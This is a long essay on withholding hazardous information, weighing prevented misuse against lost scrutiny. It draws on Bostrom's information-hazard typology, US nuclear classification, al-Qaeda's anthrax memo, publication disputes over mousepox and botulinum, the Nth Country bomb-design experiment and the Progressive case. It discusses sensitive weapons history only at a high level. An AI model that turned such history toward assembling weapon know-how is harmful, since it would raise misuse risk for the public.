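# Restricting Hazardous Information: Prevented Misuse Against Lost Scrutiny

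## Hazardous information and the ways it is restricted

Scientists, companies and governments sometimes hold knowledge that could help someone cause harm. The same knowledge might let an outsider see a danger that its holders have missed, such as a wrong assumption in a calculation or a laboratory rule that nobody follows. When the holders decide who gets it, they have to weigh the risk of misuse against the loss of outside scrutiny. Nuclear physicists faced this choice in 1939, and biologists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it now.

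### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left false information out of the definition and did not try to weigh the harms against the benefits of the same information. Both omissions matter for the choice above. A design document or safety analysis is usually mostly true, with errors its writers haven't noticed. Restricting the document hides the true parts that a misuser wants, along with the errors that a reviewer looks for and the true information whose danger the writers overlooked.

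*Misuse uplift* is how much having the information increases an actor's chance of causing deliberate harm. *Scrutiny* is the checking of a technology or programme for errors and hazards by people who can report what they find. An *independent reviewer* is someone competent to check the work whose career, budget and orders do not depend on the people who run it. A plant's own safety inspector may be excellent but not independent.

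The remaining term is *marginal*, which here means measured as the difference between what happens with the restriction and what happens without it. Suppose an engineer at a firm that builds control systems for dams finds a flaw that would let an intruder open the floodgates, and writes a report on the flaw and the planned repair. Three people want to flood the valley. The first has already worked out the flaw from an old maintenance manual. The second could not get into the control network even with the report. The third needs the report and could act on it, so keeping it secret stops only that attacker.

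The harm from secrecy should be estimated in the same way. Suppose a university hydrologist, reading the report, would have noticed that the repair leaves the gates jammed shut in a heavy flood. If the firm's own staff would have caught the fault a month later, secrecy prolongs the danger by a month. If they would never have caught it, the harm is whatever damage the jammed gates cause in the first heavy flood. Real cases are much harder to judge, because nobody can interview the attackers and a fault that nobody found leaves no record.

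### Forms of restriction

A *restriction* is any measure that limits who may have a piece of information or use a system. The mildest form is self-censorship, in which researchers voluntarily withhold their results. This keeps the work from all journal readers, friends and enemies alike, except a few chosen colleagues.

Fission physicists tried to restrict publication of their own work before the US government took much interest. Experiments in Berlin in December 1938 had shown that neutrons split uranium. From February 1939 Leo Szilard, a physicist then at Columbia University, urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish fission research, for fear of a German bomb. This first attempt failed, as Arvin Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Communication with Frédéric Joliot's group in France went badly, and the Americans disagreed among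 themselves. In April 1940 an admiral attending the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would impose none. By June the physicist Gregory Breit had a committee reading fission papers before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers, and the papers kept their original submission dates so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.

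One of the withheld papers indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong. They ignored graphite for the rest of the war and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the American result might have changed the German programme significantly. If so, withholding the paper worked by depriving the Germans of a check on their own mistake.

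Classification is the official form of restriction, in which a government marks information and punishes people who pass it on without permission. The Congressional Research Service report *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the aim as making it less likely that people or foreign nations get government information without authorization and use it against the United States. Under Executive Order 13526, which the Obama administration issued in 2009, only an authorized official may classify information, and only if the government owns, produces or controls it and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials may not classify information to hide an error or spare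 an agency embarrassment.

Classification withholds information from everyone who lacks permission to see it, including foreign spies and uncleared professors. It can also keep information from much of the government. For the most sensitive "special access programs", an agency head may limit access within the office that oversees the classification system to its director.

Compartmentalization gives each person who already has permission only the information needed for their own task, so that no single traitor or careless talker can reveal everything. The National Defense Research Committee, which organized American civilian scientists for military work, adopted the rule in 1940, when its members were anxious to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later judged that such rigid compartments had not been needed. The Manhattan Project, the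 wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, applied the rule strictly. Insiders cannot see the other tasks, so they lose the chance to notice that two pieces of work do not fit together safely.

Redaction removes chosen passages and releases the rest. Readers can check what remains but cannot tell whether the missing lines held a hazard, a mistake or neither. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear work, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. According to Quist, the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. Some redactions remove far more. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, reviewing a history of nuclear secrecy in *Inference* (2021), recalls requesting the file on his own security clearance and getting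 it back almost entirely blacked out.

Developers can withhold a hazardous ability by limiting who may use a tool. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), in April 2026 Amazon's cloud business offered the AI company Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills, only to organizations on an allow-list. It gave priority to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. By November 2026, Anthropic was restricting access by subject as well as by user. The page for its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model and the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Safeguards on Fable block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply for the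 fuller version. Outsiders can therefore test much of the system, but not what it can do in the areas that prompted the safeguards.

### Secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act

American nuclear secrecy is based on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. Quist describes the two versions as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. The first draft, in December 1945, would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only the related technology, but legislators found it hard to separate the two. News of Soviet atomic espionage in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control, and the 1946 act covered nearly all nuclear information.

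Congress created a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy defines it in *Restricted Data* as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified.

Restricted Data is restricted from the moment it exists, before any official has reviewed it. Specialists call such information "born classified" or "born secret", and DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) used *Born Secret* as the title of their book on the best-known dispute over the idea. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), stressed that subject matter alone determines whether information is restricted in this way, whatever its source. Ordinary classification covers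 only information that the government owns, produces or controls, but a private citizen's own ideas can be Restricted Data. Quist points out that the citizen might then have no right to possess the information without a clearance.

In practice officials do exercise judgement. Under the rules in force in August 2026, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are categories that officials carve out of it), the Department of Energy's director of classification decides whether new information qualifies. The director asks, among other things:

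- whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system look unbelievable
- whether it would significantly help a potential adversary, or help terrorists
- whether publishing it would benefit the public.

The director may not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. For private work, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing. Quist dates the first such decision, on a laser method of separating isotopes, to June 2001. Quist also doubts that the act permits so much discretion. On that reading, Congress itself put the information in the category, and officials can only take it out.

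Restricted Data also stays classified longer. Officials who classify other information must set a date or event for its declassification, usually no more than 25 years away. Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, as the Department of Energy noted in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know. A *clearance* is an official finding, after a background investigation, that someone is fit to have access. For the civilian nuclear companies it regulates, the NRC states in *Access to matter classified as National Security Information and Restricted Data* that a "Q" authorization gives access to Secret and Confidential Restricted Data, and an "L" only to Confidential. *Need-to-know* is decided separately for each piece of information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, someone who already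 holds the information must determine that the person asking requires it for an authorized government function. An outside critic who suspects a fault therefore has to persuade the holders that looking for it is part of the government's work.

Bernstein's account in Inference shows that a person can have a clearance without a need to know. He arrived at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the summer of 1957 with a new physics doctorate and a Q clearance, the highest for nuclear weapons research. Nobody told him or his office-mate anything, including what they were supposed to be doing, so they worked on a physics problem of their own. Later that summer he visited the Nevada test site, climbed the tower that held a bomb and noticed something that puzzled him. He had no need to know, so he did not ask, and the device received no scrutiny from him even though he was a competent physicist.

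Congress took this drawback into account. The act's policy section, printed under *Control of Information* in the U.S. Code, requires the commission to control Restricted Data for the common defence and also to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" needed for progress. The commission must release whatever it can publish without "undue risk". Quist reads that phrase, added in 1954, as a deliberate loosening of the 1946 test, which barred any publication that would adversely affect security.

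The regulations add that nobody may use the category to conceal administrative error, or to delay the release of information bearing solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" matters because some information, such as a flaw in a bomb's safety mechanism, bears on both safety and weapon design. Officials presume that the mere use of safety features is open information and that a weapon's vulnerability to unauthorized use is Restricted Data. Outsiders can learn that the features exist but will seldom learn enough to judge whether they work.

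### Two neighbouring questions

The legality of a restriction does not determine whether it does more good than harm. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland. The government argued that the article was Restricted Data, though it did not claim that Morland had seen classified documents. A federal judge stopped publication with a preliminary injunction, finding the statute neither vague nor overbroad. A law review article that the House committee reprinted the next year argued that applying the statute's controls to privately generated information almost certainly violates the constitutional guarantee of free speech. Neither legal position shows whether the injunction kept anyone from obtaining a bomb, or what errors readers might have caught in Morland's article.

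The other related question is whether openness is good for science in general. In November 1945 seven senior Manhattan Project scientists, under the chemist Richard Tolman, advised the army on what to release. In extracts from their report, which the Los Alamos physicist John Manley published in *Physics Today* in 1950, they said that concealing scientific information could not contribute to national security in the long term. They conceded that close control might make sense if war were likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty.

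That claim is about a whole nation's science, including its supply of ideas and trained people. It may well be right, but it does not help someone holding a single hazardous report decide what to do with it. The committee's working criteria come closer to helping. For each item, members asked whether people outside the project already substantially knew it, and whether a competent outsider could easily get it from theory or a minor experiment.

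### Two ways to fail

A restriction can fail to stop misusers, who may steal the information or work it out themselves. The government dropped its suit against *The Progressive*, for example, when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. A restriction can also fail by stopping reviewers who would have found something wrong. The two failures are independent, so whether a secret held or leaked does not show whether the secrecy did harm by keeping reviewers out.

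Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, an unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify anything, and people with access may not confirm or expand on the accuracy of Restricted Data they come across in print. The rule has a sound purpose, because an expert's comment would help an adversary separate good information from bad. If a disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible, officials will examine whether to declassify the information. Until they declassify it, a cleared engineer who sees a dangerous mistake in the leaked document may not point it out in public, even though a misuser can read the document.

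## Types of information hazard

The report on the dam's floodgates in the earlier example could help attackers in several ways. One attacker might follow its description of the flaw step by step, while a more skilled one might need only to hear that a flaw exists. Another might never have thought of attacking a dam until a newspaper ran a story about the report. Keeping the report secret would stop an attacker who needs the full description, but it would do little to stop anyone who has already heard of the flaw, and a public fight over the secrecy could itself lead to the newspaper story.

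Bostrom sorted information hazards by differences of this kind, which he called modes of information transfer. He distinguished six:

| Mode | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data hazard | Specific data that create risk if disseminated | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Idea hazard | A general idea that creates a risk if disseminated, even without a detailed specification | The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb |
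| Attention hazard | Merely drawing attention to particularly potent or relevant ideas or data increases risk, even if people already "know" them | A public debate about defence against viruses, which may tell an adversary that viruses make promising weapons |
| Template hazard | Presenting a template enables distinctive modes of information transfer and so creates risk | A bad role model, whose habits people copy without noticing |
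| Signaling hazard | Words or actions indirectly transmit information about some hidden quality of the sender, which creates risk | A scholar who works on a topic popular with crackpots and loses standing with colleagues |
| Evocation hazard | The particular way of presenting some content can activate undesirable mental states and processes | A vivid account of an event, which can stir feelings that a dry one would not |

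In its guide to information hazards, the research group Convergence Analysis points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. When nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers the term "potential information hazard", since "information hazard" would otherwise apply to all of biology.

### Data and ideas

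Secrecy works best for detailed data, such as a blueprint, because someone who knows only that the machine exists still has to work out thousands of particulars. An idea may fit in a sentence, and nobody can make it secret again once people have heard it. Bostrom adds that the idea may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Withholding the data therefore gives less protection against a skilled team than against an amateur.

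A successful demonstration reveals an idea even if every document about it stays secret. On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a fission bomb, and President Truman announced the same day that the weapon was atomic. Until then, a government with no spies in the Manhattan Project could not be sure that such a bomb would work. Bostrom observes that such a demonstration makes it more likely that someone else will try to repeat the achievement and succeed.

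Suppose a finance minister thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an atomic bomb is possible, and a programme to build one would cost a billion dollars. Even if the country's engineers are certain to succeed if a bomb is possible, the programme is worth funding only if a bomb would be worth more than five billion dollars. After another country explodes one, the minister is nearly certain that a bomb is possible, and the threshold falls to about a billion. The minister may now fund the programme despite having learned nothing about how to build a bomb.

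The United States could not use the atomic bomb without revealing that such a weapon was possible. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed a year later, could still delay other countries by protecting designs and production methods, but it could not undo that revelation. The bomb's use probably taught the Soviet Union less than it taught others, since Soviet spies had already been reporting on the project.

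Identifying the hardest part of the work helps in deciding which details to restrict. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), many harms require several pieces of information, and one piece is less hazardous when many of the others remain unknown. The most hazardous piece is the hardest to discover, because it saves a misuser the most work. It may be an experimental result or tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey. Restricting the data gives little protection if the hardest part was the idea and the idea is already public.

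### Attention

An attention hazard can arise without anyone disclosing anything new. An adversary has to search many possible ways of doing harm for an effective one, and a speech or headline that singles out a few potent methods shortens the search. The fact that information was already public is therefore often a fairly good defence of publishing it, but not a complete one.

*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) gives the example of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists assembled from synthetic DNA. Publishing their methods led to media coverage that spelled out the implications, probably to a much larger audience than the virology paper reached.

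Censorship can have the same effect. Bostrom writes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and pursue it harder. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The suit against *The Progressive* also drew attention to the article it was meant to suppress. Banning a weapon can draw attention to it too. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers considered the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own.

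Keeping information secret from the start avoids this problem, but trying to suppress it later may make the problem worse. Lewis and colleagues point out that a high-profile argument over whether scientists should have released something publicizes it, and that misusers can learn from the argument which methods experts fear. The publicity also rewards researchers who want notoriety.

### The al-Qaeda memo

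A memo from al-Qaeda's files offers rare direct evidence that warnings can have this effect. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two computers for $1,100 to replace a smashed laptop (ArtsJournal, 2004). The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. A US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them (Taipei Times, 2002). Cullison described the contents in *The Atlantic* in September 2004.

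The files included a message to Atef dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reprint much of it from Cullison's article. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about the weapons. Despite their extreme danger, he wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had repeatedly voiced concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials. He then recommended finding a specialist.

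The memo was a private message between two leaders planning a programme. Al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to deceive Atef about where the idea came from, so the memo is good evidence that he believed he got it from Western warnings. It also shows that the part of the warnings he remembered was the claim that the weapons were easy to make.

Al-Zawahiri did not identify the warnings in his memo. Following the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he meant a television appearance by the US defense secretary, William Cohen, in November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan. Their suggestion fits the memo well enough but is still a guess.

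The memo also does not show that al-Qaeda would have ignored such weapons if Western officials had kept quiet. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) dates the pursuit to the 1990s, when the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan. Bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, the year before the memo.

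These accounts partly concern other kinds of weapon, and the memo's wording is consistent with both stories. Bergen, in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, takes "these weapons" to mean chemical and biological ones, while Pita and Gunaratna apply the sentence to biological weapons. If it covers chemical weapons too, al-Zawahiri's claim is hard to believe, because the Tokyo attack had made chemical terrorism world news four years earlier. If it covers only biological weapons, Western warnings may have turned an existing interest in unconventional weapons towards biological ones. Lewis and colleagues write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme, but the memo cannot establish this.

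The warnings did not enable the group to carry out an attack. Its programme failed for lack of materials and skilled people, which a television interview could not supply. The proposed start-up budget was $2,000 to $4,000, according to Cullison's article as quoted in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004). Al-Zawahiri's reading included mid-twentieth-century journal articles and books from 1921, 1949 and 1964. According to Pita and Gunaratna, the first scientist he recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the group abandoned its Kandahar laboratory when the American-led invasion began the next year.

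This history also makes the memo an awkward example of Bostrom's concept, which covers only true information. Anthrax is dangerous, but al-Zawahiri was attracted by the claim that such weapons are simple to make, and his own programme suggests otherwise. Pita and Gunaratna note that even military programmes have found large-scale production difficult. If so, part of the harm came from an exaggeration, and an independent expert who corrected it in public might have made the weapons look less attractive, but silence would have prevented that correction as well as the warning.

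Officials who warn the public therefore have to weigh the attention a warning may attract against the preparations it may prompt. Peter Bergen found in CTC Sentinel (2026) that terrorists have so far made only crude chemical and biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Bergen nevertheless thinks that AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers, and he takes the danger more seriously because industry leaders are warning about it. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly warned that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Such a warning may be justified and still reach someone like al-Zawahiri. It would probably do less harm if it also explained what remains difficult.

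### Other hazards that bear on secrecy

The remaining three modes matter less here, though each affects secrecy. Template hazards include processes and ways of organizing work, which a rival may copy without seeing any classified documents. Evocation hazards often accompany attention hazards, and Cohen's bag of sugar was probably more memorable than a table of casualty estimates would have been. Signaling hazards can reduce scrutiny even when no official restricts information. Bostrom suggests that the most capable researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, leaving an important danger unstudied.

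Bostrom's second list classifies hazards by their effects. An *enemy hazard* exists when an enemy or potential enemy obtains information that makes it stronger and so more of a threat. His main example is military research, because spies may steal the results and an army may end up fighting its own country's inventions. He suggests that a country may be unable to keep secrets more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its rival. If so, inventing new generations faster would give both countries more destructive weapons sooner, without widening the leader's lead. Tighter classification might not help in that situation, but slower research could.

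An *information-burying hazard* exists when irrelevant information makes relevant information harder to find for anyone with limited computational resources, including human readers. Suppose a water company publishes ten thousand pages of maintenance logs, and one page records a failed safety valve. An outside engineer with only a weekend to read them may well miss that page even though the company has withheld nothing, so publishing more can reduce scrutiny.

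Making information harder to notice or understand can also hinder misuse. Lewis and colleagues mention "security by obscurity" as a middle course for biologists, who might write in jargon that professionals understand easily or avoid pointing out how someone could misuse a discovery. This favours trained reviewers over amateurs, but Lewis and colleagues warn that it has drawbacks and may work less well as the scientific literature becomes more accessible.

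### Information hazards in biotechnology

Bostrom's examples range widely and include a jingle that a listener can't forget. Lewis and colleagues applied the concept to biology. They thought officials paid too much attention to dangerous materials and too little to dangerous information. They argued that biological knowledge does not divide neatly into open and secret knowledge. Much of it is *dual use*, meaning the same finding can help someone make a treatment or a weapon, and most new findings add a little to what is already public.

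They recommended that scientists try to predict which work will produce hazardous information before doing it, since many people already know the result by the time it is published. They also recommended that scientists ask how much the information would help good and bad actors and, if they disclose it, do so in the way that most disadvantages bad actors, for example by verifying who gets access.

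They tested the approach on three cases, including the bird flu experiments that led to a dispute over publication in 2011 and 2012. In another case, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations modified the mousepox virus, found that it killed vaccinated mice, and published the result in 2001. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone would use the result to make a smallpox virus that could escape the vaccine. The Australian government leaned towards publication because another group might make the same kind of change without realizing how dangerous it was. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

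Two other researchers at the same institution thought that anyone could have predicted the result. If they were right, skilled misusers and skilled defenders both learned little from the paper that they could not have worked out themselves. Lewis and colleagues put more weight on the worst outcome, a catastrophe that could threaten civilization, and concluded that disclosure needed a stronger justification.

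In the third case, researchers reported in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. For that reason, the journal agreed to let them withhold its genetic sequence. This was a standard response to a data hazard, but it sharply limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both how much the sequence differed from known types and whether existing antitoxins worked. The restriction had kept the data from people who could have shown sooner that the toxin was less alarming than it seemed.

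Lewis and colleagues concluded that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm in this case. They also advise scientists to treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. This advice can backfire if caution means withholding data. Scientists withheld the toxin's sequence because the danger seemed great, but this made the danger harder to assess. Lewis and colleagues partly address this problem by adding that information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable.

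### Limits of the typology

Bostrom's list does not indicate how likely or serious each harm is. Its more than two dozen entries include both the spoiler hazard (the risk that learning the ending will ruin a story) and the enemy hazard. One publication can fall under several headings. The horsepox paper released specific methods, showed that the assembly was possible and drew press attention, so it presented data, idea and attention hazards. The number of headings does not measure how much easier the paper made an attack.

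The list is also lopsided as a guide to what to restrict, because nearly every entry describes harm from information that spreads. Bostrom mentions that suppression can backfire, but chiefly because it attracts adversaries. Lewis and colleagues also name harms that secrecy does to everyone else. It can impair an emergency response, leave well-meaning people more likely to misuse something by accident, and weaken those who would defend against an attack. An editor who checked the botulinum paper against Bostrom's list in 2013 would have found a data hazard and probably an enemy hazard, but nothing that would have led the editor to ask who else could test whether the antitoxins worked.

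## Would the misuser learn it anyway?

In the dam example, secrecy could not keep the flaw from the attacker who had already worked it out from an old maintenance manual. *Counterfactual availability* is the chance that an actor would get the same knowledge even if its holders restricted it. The higher that chance, the less a restriction can achieve. Suppose another attacker has a 95% chance of learning the flaw if the firm publishes its report and a 70% chance if the firm keeps it secret. Secrecy lowers that attacker's chance by 25 percentage points, and any harm it prevents must come from that reduction.

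In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this "counterfactual possession" and give three routes to it. An attacker may discover the knowledge independently, as the one with the manual did. Attackers may share it, so if that attacker posts the flaw on a forum, the others no longer need the report. Or someone else may publish it, perhaps an engineer at another firm whose dams use the same controls. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging availability by the most capable attacker. A foreign intelligence service might find the flaw in a week, while many less capable people never would. They also apply the question to defenders, because publication helps defenders less if they would have found the flaw anyway.

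Information also becomes more available over time. If the flaw in the gates stays secret for three years and the firm repairs them in that time, an attacker who learns of the flaw in the fourth year gains nothing. There is no comparable repair against a bomb, so a country that learns how to build one after a three-year delay can still build it. The restriction has then only postponed the danger, though the delay may be quite valuable.

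### Scattered facts and assembled accounts

People often disagree about whether something is secret, because the facts are public but nobody has put them together. The House Committee on Government Operations gives the example of a Navy paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months during the Second World War with almost no loss of speed. The Navy's patent counsel testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyse and copy it within a reasonable time. He still thought a patent application for it should be secret, because an application is "a book which tells the complete story".

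An account that assembles public facts can be more useful than the facts alone, because its author has already found them, picked out the ones that matter and discarded the wrong ones. If someone with inside knowledge vouches for the account, readers can also stop wondering whether it is right.

In the *Progressive* case the government argued that it could classify information from public sources once somebody had assembled it in a dangerous form, which would mean that a reader using only a library could create a secret. But the easier it is to assemble another such account, the weaker the argument for restricting the first. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tried to measure how hard that would be.

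### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about the unknown "Nth country" that might come next. In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to see whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, which published newly declassified records of the experiment.

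David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just finished their doctorates, began work half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an army officer who also had a new doctorate, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, handled the technical correspondence with them. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, edited by Frank (1967), includes the participants' notes on what they had known beforehand. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden, whose subject was liquid helium, tried to show all the nuclear physics he knew at his job interview, and found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

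The physicists could use any unclassified source they could find, but they had to work inside the laboratory fence with Q clearances, because the Atomic Energy Act would make their design Restricted Data even if every fact in it came from a library book. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that a committee of laboratory staff communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by raising an eyebrow. The staff volunteered nothing, and Frank compared the committee to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The physicists could ask for experiments and calculations but had to specify exactly what they wanted.

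The physicists submitted their final report in December 1966, and in April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test. The work had taken about three man-years. According to Frank's 1967 volume, writing the main report took about half a man-year, while according to the 1969 account, all the documentation took almost half the total time. The design itself therefore took less than three man-years.

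A government in a hurry might have finished sooner. Dobson and Pipkorn chose the harder of two known types of weapon before Selden joined them, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and two Livermore reviewers remarked that the rulers of an Nth country might have preferred quick results. The written-only rule also left them without colleagues to argue with their ideas. Other conditions made their task easier. Under the rules, they were to assume that any material could take any shape, which removed manufacturing problems, and the laboratory's senior staff acted as their support groups. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known, and they had two decades of published physics to read.

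For a long time outsiders could not tell whether the design would have worked. The historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that censors had removed from the summary report almost everything that bore on the question. The remaining text showed that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures and that the reviewers thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. The only favourable verdict Wellerstein could find was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had promised "a pretty impressive bang" on the order of Hiroshima.

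The records published in 2025 make a total failure much less likely. When Frank and the physicists briefed government agencies in 1968, Frank said that the experiment's success was an unclassified fact. A State Department notice for one of these briefings also described the design as workable. Both statements rest on the laboratory's judgement of a device that nobody built, and the size of the explosion it would have produced is still uncertain. But Wellerstein's objection that only the young physicists seemed to believe in the design no longer holds.

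The result does not show that anyone could have done it. When asked at a briefing, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded. Livermore was selective in choosing physicists and even more selective in choosing postdoctoral researchers, and Frank placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

They also had no plutonium or enriched uranium, the *fissile material* for a bomb, and the experiment excluded the problem of getting it by design. An appendix on costs, which the National Security Archive summarizes, gave a typical estimate of $60 million for the necessary plant, plus several hundred people to run it. A country that stole a finished design would have avoided three man-years of work, which is little compared with building and staffing that plant. A small group that had obtained the material but had no such physicists would have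 gained much more from the design. Selden later said that a terrorist group could succeed if it were technically savvy and had a lot of resources.

Government reviewers still treat public information as dangerous once it has been assembled. Before releasing the reports, they removed the physicists' discussion of the open literature and the relevant bibliography entries, although every item was public. The censorship is reasonable, because a good reading list would save a new team much of the searching, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how much of the design came from public sources.

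### The case against *The Progressive*

The same question was central to the *Progressive* case, which concerned the hydrogen bomb. In February 1979 the editors sent Howard Morland's article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. The officials replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

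The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that Morland's article also contained core information that nobody had published. It saw the main danger in explaining certain concepts together for the first time. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) agreed. He found no correct description of the American design in the public domain and credited Morland with skill in recognizing which facts mattered. Warren thought the article might let a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get the weapon sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also required a large, sophisticated industry.

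Events soon cast doubt on his finding about the public domain. In June the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) about a weapons report that the government had declassified some years earlier. It had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for at least three years. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found it there, and the government reclassified it in May 1979. Knoll said the government acknowledged that the report contained more secrets than Morland's article. The magazine's later account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, adds that the government admitted declassifying scores of such documents by mistake.

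Knoll was a party to the case, but if he was right, Warren's finding was already wrong when Warren made it. Even so, a report on a shelf in New Mexico helps a foreign weapons programme only if somebody finds it and recognises what it is.

*The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) publishes private letters in which two physicists argued over that point. Hans Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950, had sworn an affidavit for the government. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore, thought there was no secret left to protect. He sent Bethe published articles and other papers, some of them about a Soviet physicist who had openly described one of the relevant ideas to Western scientists in 1976. Officials in Washington had then telephoned American laboratories and urged them to keep the talk quiet.

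Bethe and Kidder agreed about what each article contained. Bethe thought that a foreigner would have to be "very astute" to put the right two articles together, and that the most creative scientists do not read much. Kidder replied that any country able to build a fission bomb could also set up a competent study group, which would search the literature systematically. He saw no chance that such a group would miss the articles or fail to draw the conclusion from them. He added that if the secret was as important as the government claimed, no serious country would search for it amateurishly.

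Bethe's best evidence was France, whose able and highly motivated scientists had taken ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. He dated the first French bomb to 1958, but the test was in 1960, so the gap was nearer eight years. Kidder answered that technical or political obstacles might explain the delay, and that the French did not have the Soviet disclosure to read. In an undated final note, Bethe still disagreed about France but wrote that Kidder was right about two of the exhibits. According to Morland, Kidder takes this as an admission that the secret was already public. Bethe seems to have conceded less than that. Kidder's previous letter had made a specific factual point about each of those exhibits, and Bethe may have been accepting only those points.

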